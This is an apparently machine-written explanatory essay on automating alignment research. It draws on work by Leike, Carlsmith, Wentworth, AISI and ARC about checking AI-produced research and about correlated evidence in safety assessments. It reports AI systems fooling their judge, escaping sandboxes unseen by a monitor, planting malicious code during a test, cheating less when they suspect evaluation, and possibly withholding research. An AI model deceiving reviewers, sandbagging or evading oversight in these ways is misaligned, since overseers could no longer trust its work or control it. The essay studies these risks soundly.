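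In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, proposed building a system that helps people find better alignment methods, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. In a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Leike writes that this system only has to be capable enough to make more progress than people can. In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a new team at OpenAI with this plan. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI in four years, by first building a trustworthy AI researcher of human ability.

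Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. According to a summary in Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*, a trusted system slightly short of superintelligence could do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work within a few months.

People would then have to judge all that research. Leike thinks they can, because evaluating work is easier than producing it. He argues that this holds for academic research, including alignment research, though not for everything. One exception he gives in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

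In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, those researchers probably won't keep up. He also argues that if people could build a safe superintelligence without help, they could build a safe AI researcher at the level of a top human expert, because that is no harder.

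Carlsmith expects some research to be much easier to judge than the rest. The easiest kind aims to raise a number, such as a test score. Ordinary science is harder, but experiments and mathematical proofs have a good record of exposing its mistakes. People judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and they often disagree. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to test better ways of judging the conceptual work.

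### Faults the checker doesn't look for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees with the whole approach. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it could be in ways he had never noticed. For example, a desk and screen can hold the neck at an awkward angle, and the owner may not connect this with later pain. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI to have similar hidden faults, because the people ordering it don't know what to pay attention to.

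He presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, who he says thinks that checking solutions is generally easy. Several commenters reply that this misdescribes Christiano's view, which is that checking is easier than producing. That can be true even when checking is hard. One commenter can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper but couldn't make one. A hidden fault in the grinder matters to this argument only if making a better one would have been easier for the buyer than noticing the fault.

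Another reply compares using AI for alignment research with leaving the research to people. Suppose people have built an AI twice as capable as they are and must now align one four times as capable. If the first AI is aligned, they are better off with its help. If it isn't, more research by people alone probably won't save them.

Wentworth answers that a single property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI, and whether its idea of a "human" matches ours in unfamiliar situations. One commenter accepts that some deception would escape detection, but points out that developers could use the deception they do find to estimate how often their training produces deceptive models, then change the training or stop. This depends on their willingness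 to stop, which another commenter doubts.

Much of this dispute is about whether delegation saves work and whether it is safe, which are different questions. The work saved depends on how much easier checking is than producing, while safety depends on how often checkers miss the most dangerous faults. Leike's claim could be right about the first question and still leave the second open. More computing power wouldn't necessarily help, because people may be unable to write the specification, as in Wentworth's example of choosing the best fridge for his long-term values.

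According to a comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, developers who reward an AI for research that looks promising to a reviewer also reward it for fooling the reviewer. Google DeepMind's solver learned to do this by impersonating its judge.

### Measuring alignment through proxies

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) develop this worry without assuming that any AI is trying to deceive anyone. In the programme they consider, each generation of AI systems helps people study the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps to assess its successor.

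Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it would cause one. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker models.

Performance gap recovered is one proxy for how well people could train an AI on tasks they can't judge. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the true answers gets 90%. If the strong model gets 81% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 21 of the 30 missing points, or 70% of the gap. AI agents can already work on raising this number, and anyone with the true answers can check it. But these questions have known answers, and it is a matter of judgement whether a result on them carries over to tasks people can't judge.

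Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear success criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Current models are also weaker on open-ended work. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that no earlier public model had, but chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks in Claude Mythos 5.2, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

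Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. If agents also start to design the proxies, a flaw in one proxy will affect every later study that uses it.

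### Can later research correct the mistakes?

Science usually survives bad judgement because later work corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because they may discover their mistake only when a dangerous AI is released.

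Leike is more optimistic. He argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*). There is some evidence that this happens. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could correct its assessment after those incidents because they did limited damage. Improving safeguards step by step works only as long as people can recover from a model's first serious failure.

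A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that research on making AI more capable doesn't face the same difficulty. Developers can eventually measure its success by revenue, and they can try again after a failure. AI systems may therefore become good at improving AI before anyone can trust them to make it safe.

### Ten sound studies and one wrong assumption

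A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, a mistake in that theory undermines them all.

Suppose that before the studies there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each study tempts it to misbehave in a different way. A safe model always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming is

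(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024)

or about 0.1%.

But all ten studies assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, and that a scheming model would then recognise every test and pass it. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten rises to

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1

or about 10.1%. The probability that the model is scheming is now 9.2%, more than 90 times the first estimate.

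| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | If there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 9.1% | 50% |

If the assumption is wrong, the ten passes are no evidence that the model is safe, because a scheming model would also have passed. Each paper could still report its experiment accurately, and rerunning the experiments would confirm every result.

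Ninety more studies of the same kind would hardly change the estimated probability of scheming, but one study that tested their shared assumption, and reduced the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, would lower the estimate to 1.1%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look for what the studies have in common before checking them one by one.

Common assumptions are difficult to find. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. AI researchers with the same weights and training data may share blind spots, and so may the people who review their work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models, and such a reviewer could share those models' blind spots.

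Asking an AI to select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection. Debate doesn't solve the problem either, because it breaks a claim into logical steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and related probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from engineering safety cases, which sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

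### What good research shows about its author

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen reports from an AI researcher and find no errors, the 3/n rule lets them be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its reports on similar tasks contain errors they would recognise. This result doesn't limit how often its reports contain errors the reviewers would miss, or how often it makes errors on other kinds of tasks.

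Reviewers can't tell the system's motives from the reports, because a system that wants to help could write the same 300 reports as one that wants to earn trust until it has more power. They can't rule out hidden abilities either. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI might hold back its best research, and reviewers can't find the ideas it withheld by checking the ones it submitted. Finally, the reports show how the system behaves when nobody is checking only if it can't tell whether anyone is.

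Developers therefore need other evidence about the system, such as evidence that it isn't capable of successful deception. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out what situation it is in and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its motives. The paper makes this argument for the Gemini models current at the time.

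The argument gets weaker as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts made by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. Because the researchers asked for the escapes, the result is evidence of ability rather than motive.

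### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. This makes its good behaviour in that test much weaker evidence about what it would do elsewhere, because a model that always behaves well would probably get nearly the same result as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. The finding doesn't show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, since it may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

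Researchers could look only at the remaining 4% of cases, where the model doesn't say it suspects a test, but they would need about 7,500 runs to collect 300 of them. The model might still have recognised some of these tests without saying so, and the situations that don't make it suspicious may differ from the ones that matter most.

A better test is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Claude Fable 5.2. In one task that offered an opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but it shows that a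 low rate of cheating in an obvious test can be misleading.

Anthropic has also looked for this effect inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results of the audit.

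In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. They investigated an incident from July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

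Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested caused the improvement. More tests won't resolve this disagreement if the models can tell they are being tested.

### Estimating rare behaviour without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to avoid the problem by estimating a model's behaviour from its internal workings, as one of its researchers describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Testers might never see catastrophic behaviour, but the calculations that would produce it must be somewhere in the model.

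Reading a program could reveal a rare failure that testing would probably miss. Suppose a program misbehaves only if 30 input bits match a secret pattern. With random inputs, this happens about once in a billion runs. A million tests would miss it 99.9% of the time, and it would take about three billion clean tests to rule out a rate that low. Someone who can read the program can calculate the rate without running it, by raising 1/2 to the 30th power.

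Nobody can read a neural network in this way, so ARC looks for approximations. Its Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that for every type of network, some method of estimating behaviour from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. It starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, calculates the average, spread and similar statistics of the first layer's values, then uses those to calculate the next layer's, and so on until it reaches the output.

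This works for typical networks with random weights, but training gives real models structure that can make such an estimate wrong. In the 30-bit example, suppose the last 15 bits always copy the first 15, and the secret pattern has the same repetition. The program then misbehaves once in about 33,000 runs rather than once in a billion. The estimate was wrong because it treated related events as independent, the same mistake as in the example of the ten studies.

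ARC hopes to correct such errors by watching the model during training and recording structure as it appears. A finished model might be too hard to analyse, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. If this works, developers could estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour and train the model until the estimate was low enough.

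Most of this plan remains undone. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. It has spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining good behaviour. No one there can yet explain how to detect that a model has produced a good-looking output for the wrong reasons. The algorithm for simple networks is progress, but it can't yet support a claim about Claude or GPT.

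### Which results reviewers can check directly

Reviewers can check an estimator of this kind by applying it to behaviour that is common enough to sample and comparing its estimate with the sampling result. Other alignment results also have a part that a weaker verifier can test and a part that needs judgement.

| Result from an AI researcher | Direct check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
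| A theorem about an oversight method | Run a proof checker | Whether real models and people meet its assumptions |
| A prompt that makes a model misbehave | Give the model the prompt | How often this would happen in real use |
| A higher score on an honesty test | Rerun the test | Whether the score reflects honesty outside the test |
| A tool for finding hidden faults | Plant faults in models and see whether the tool finds them | Whether real faults resemble the planted ones |
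| A prediction about how a model will behave | Run the experiment | Whether similar predictions hold in situations nobody can safely create |
| A claim that a model has no hidden motives | None | Almost everything |

Evidence of danger is generally easier to check than evidence of safety, for the same reason that one failing input proves that a program has a bug. A reviewer who can reproduce a serious failure doesn't need to trust the AI that found it. Carlsmith considers automated research valuable for finding evidence of danger even if it never produces a way to build superintelligence safely.

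Researchers can also measure how well people judge the fuzzier work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts research questions that experts can answer, or using completed projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. They also propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also using an AI, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team missed would be a false acceptance rate for this kind of research, but only for the kinds of errors the first team thought to plant.
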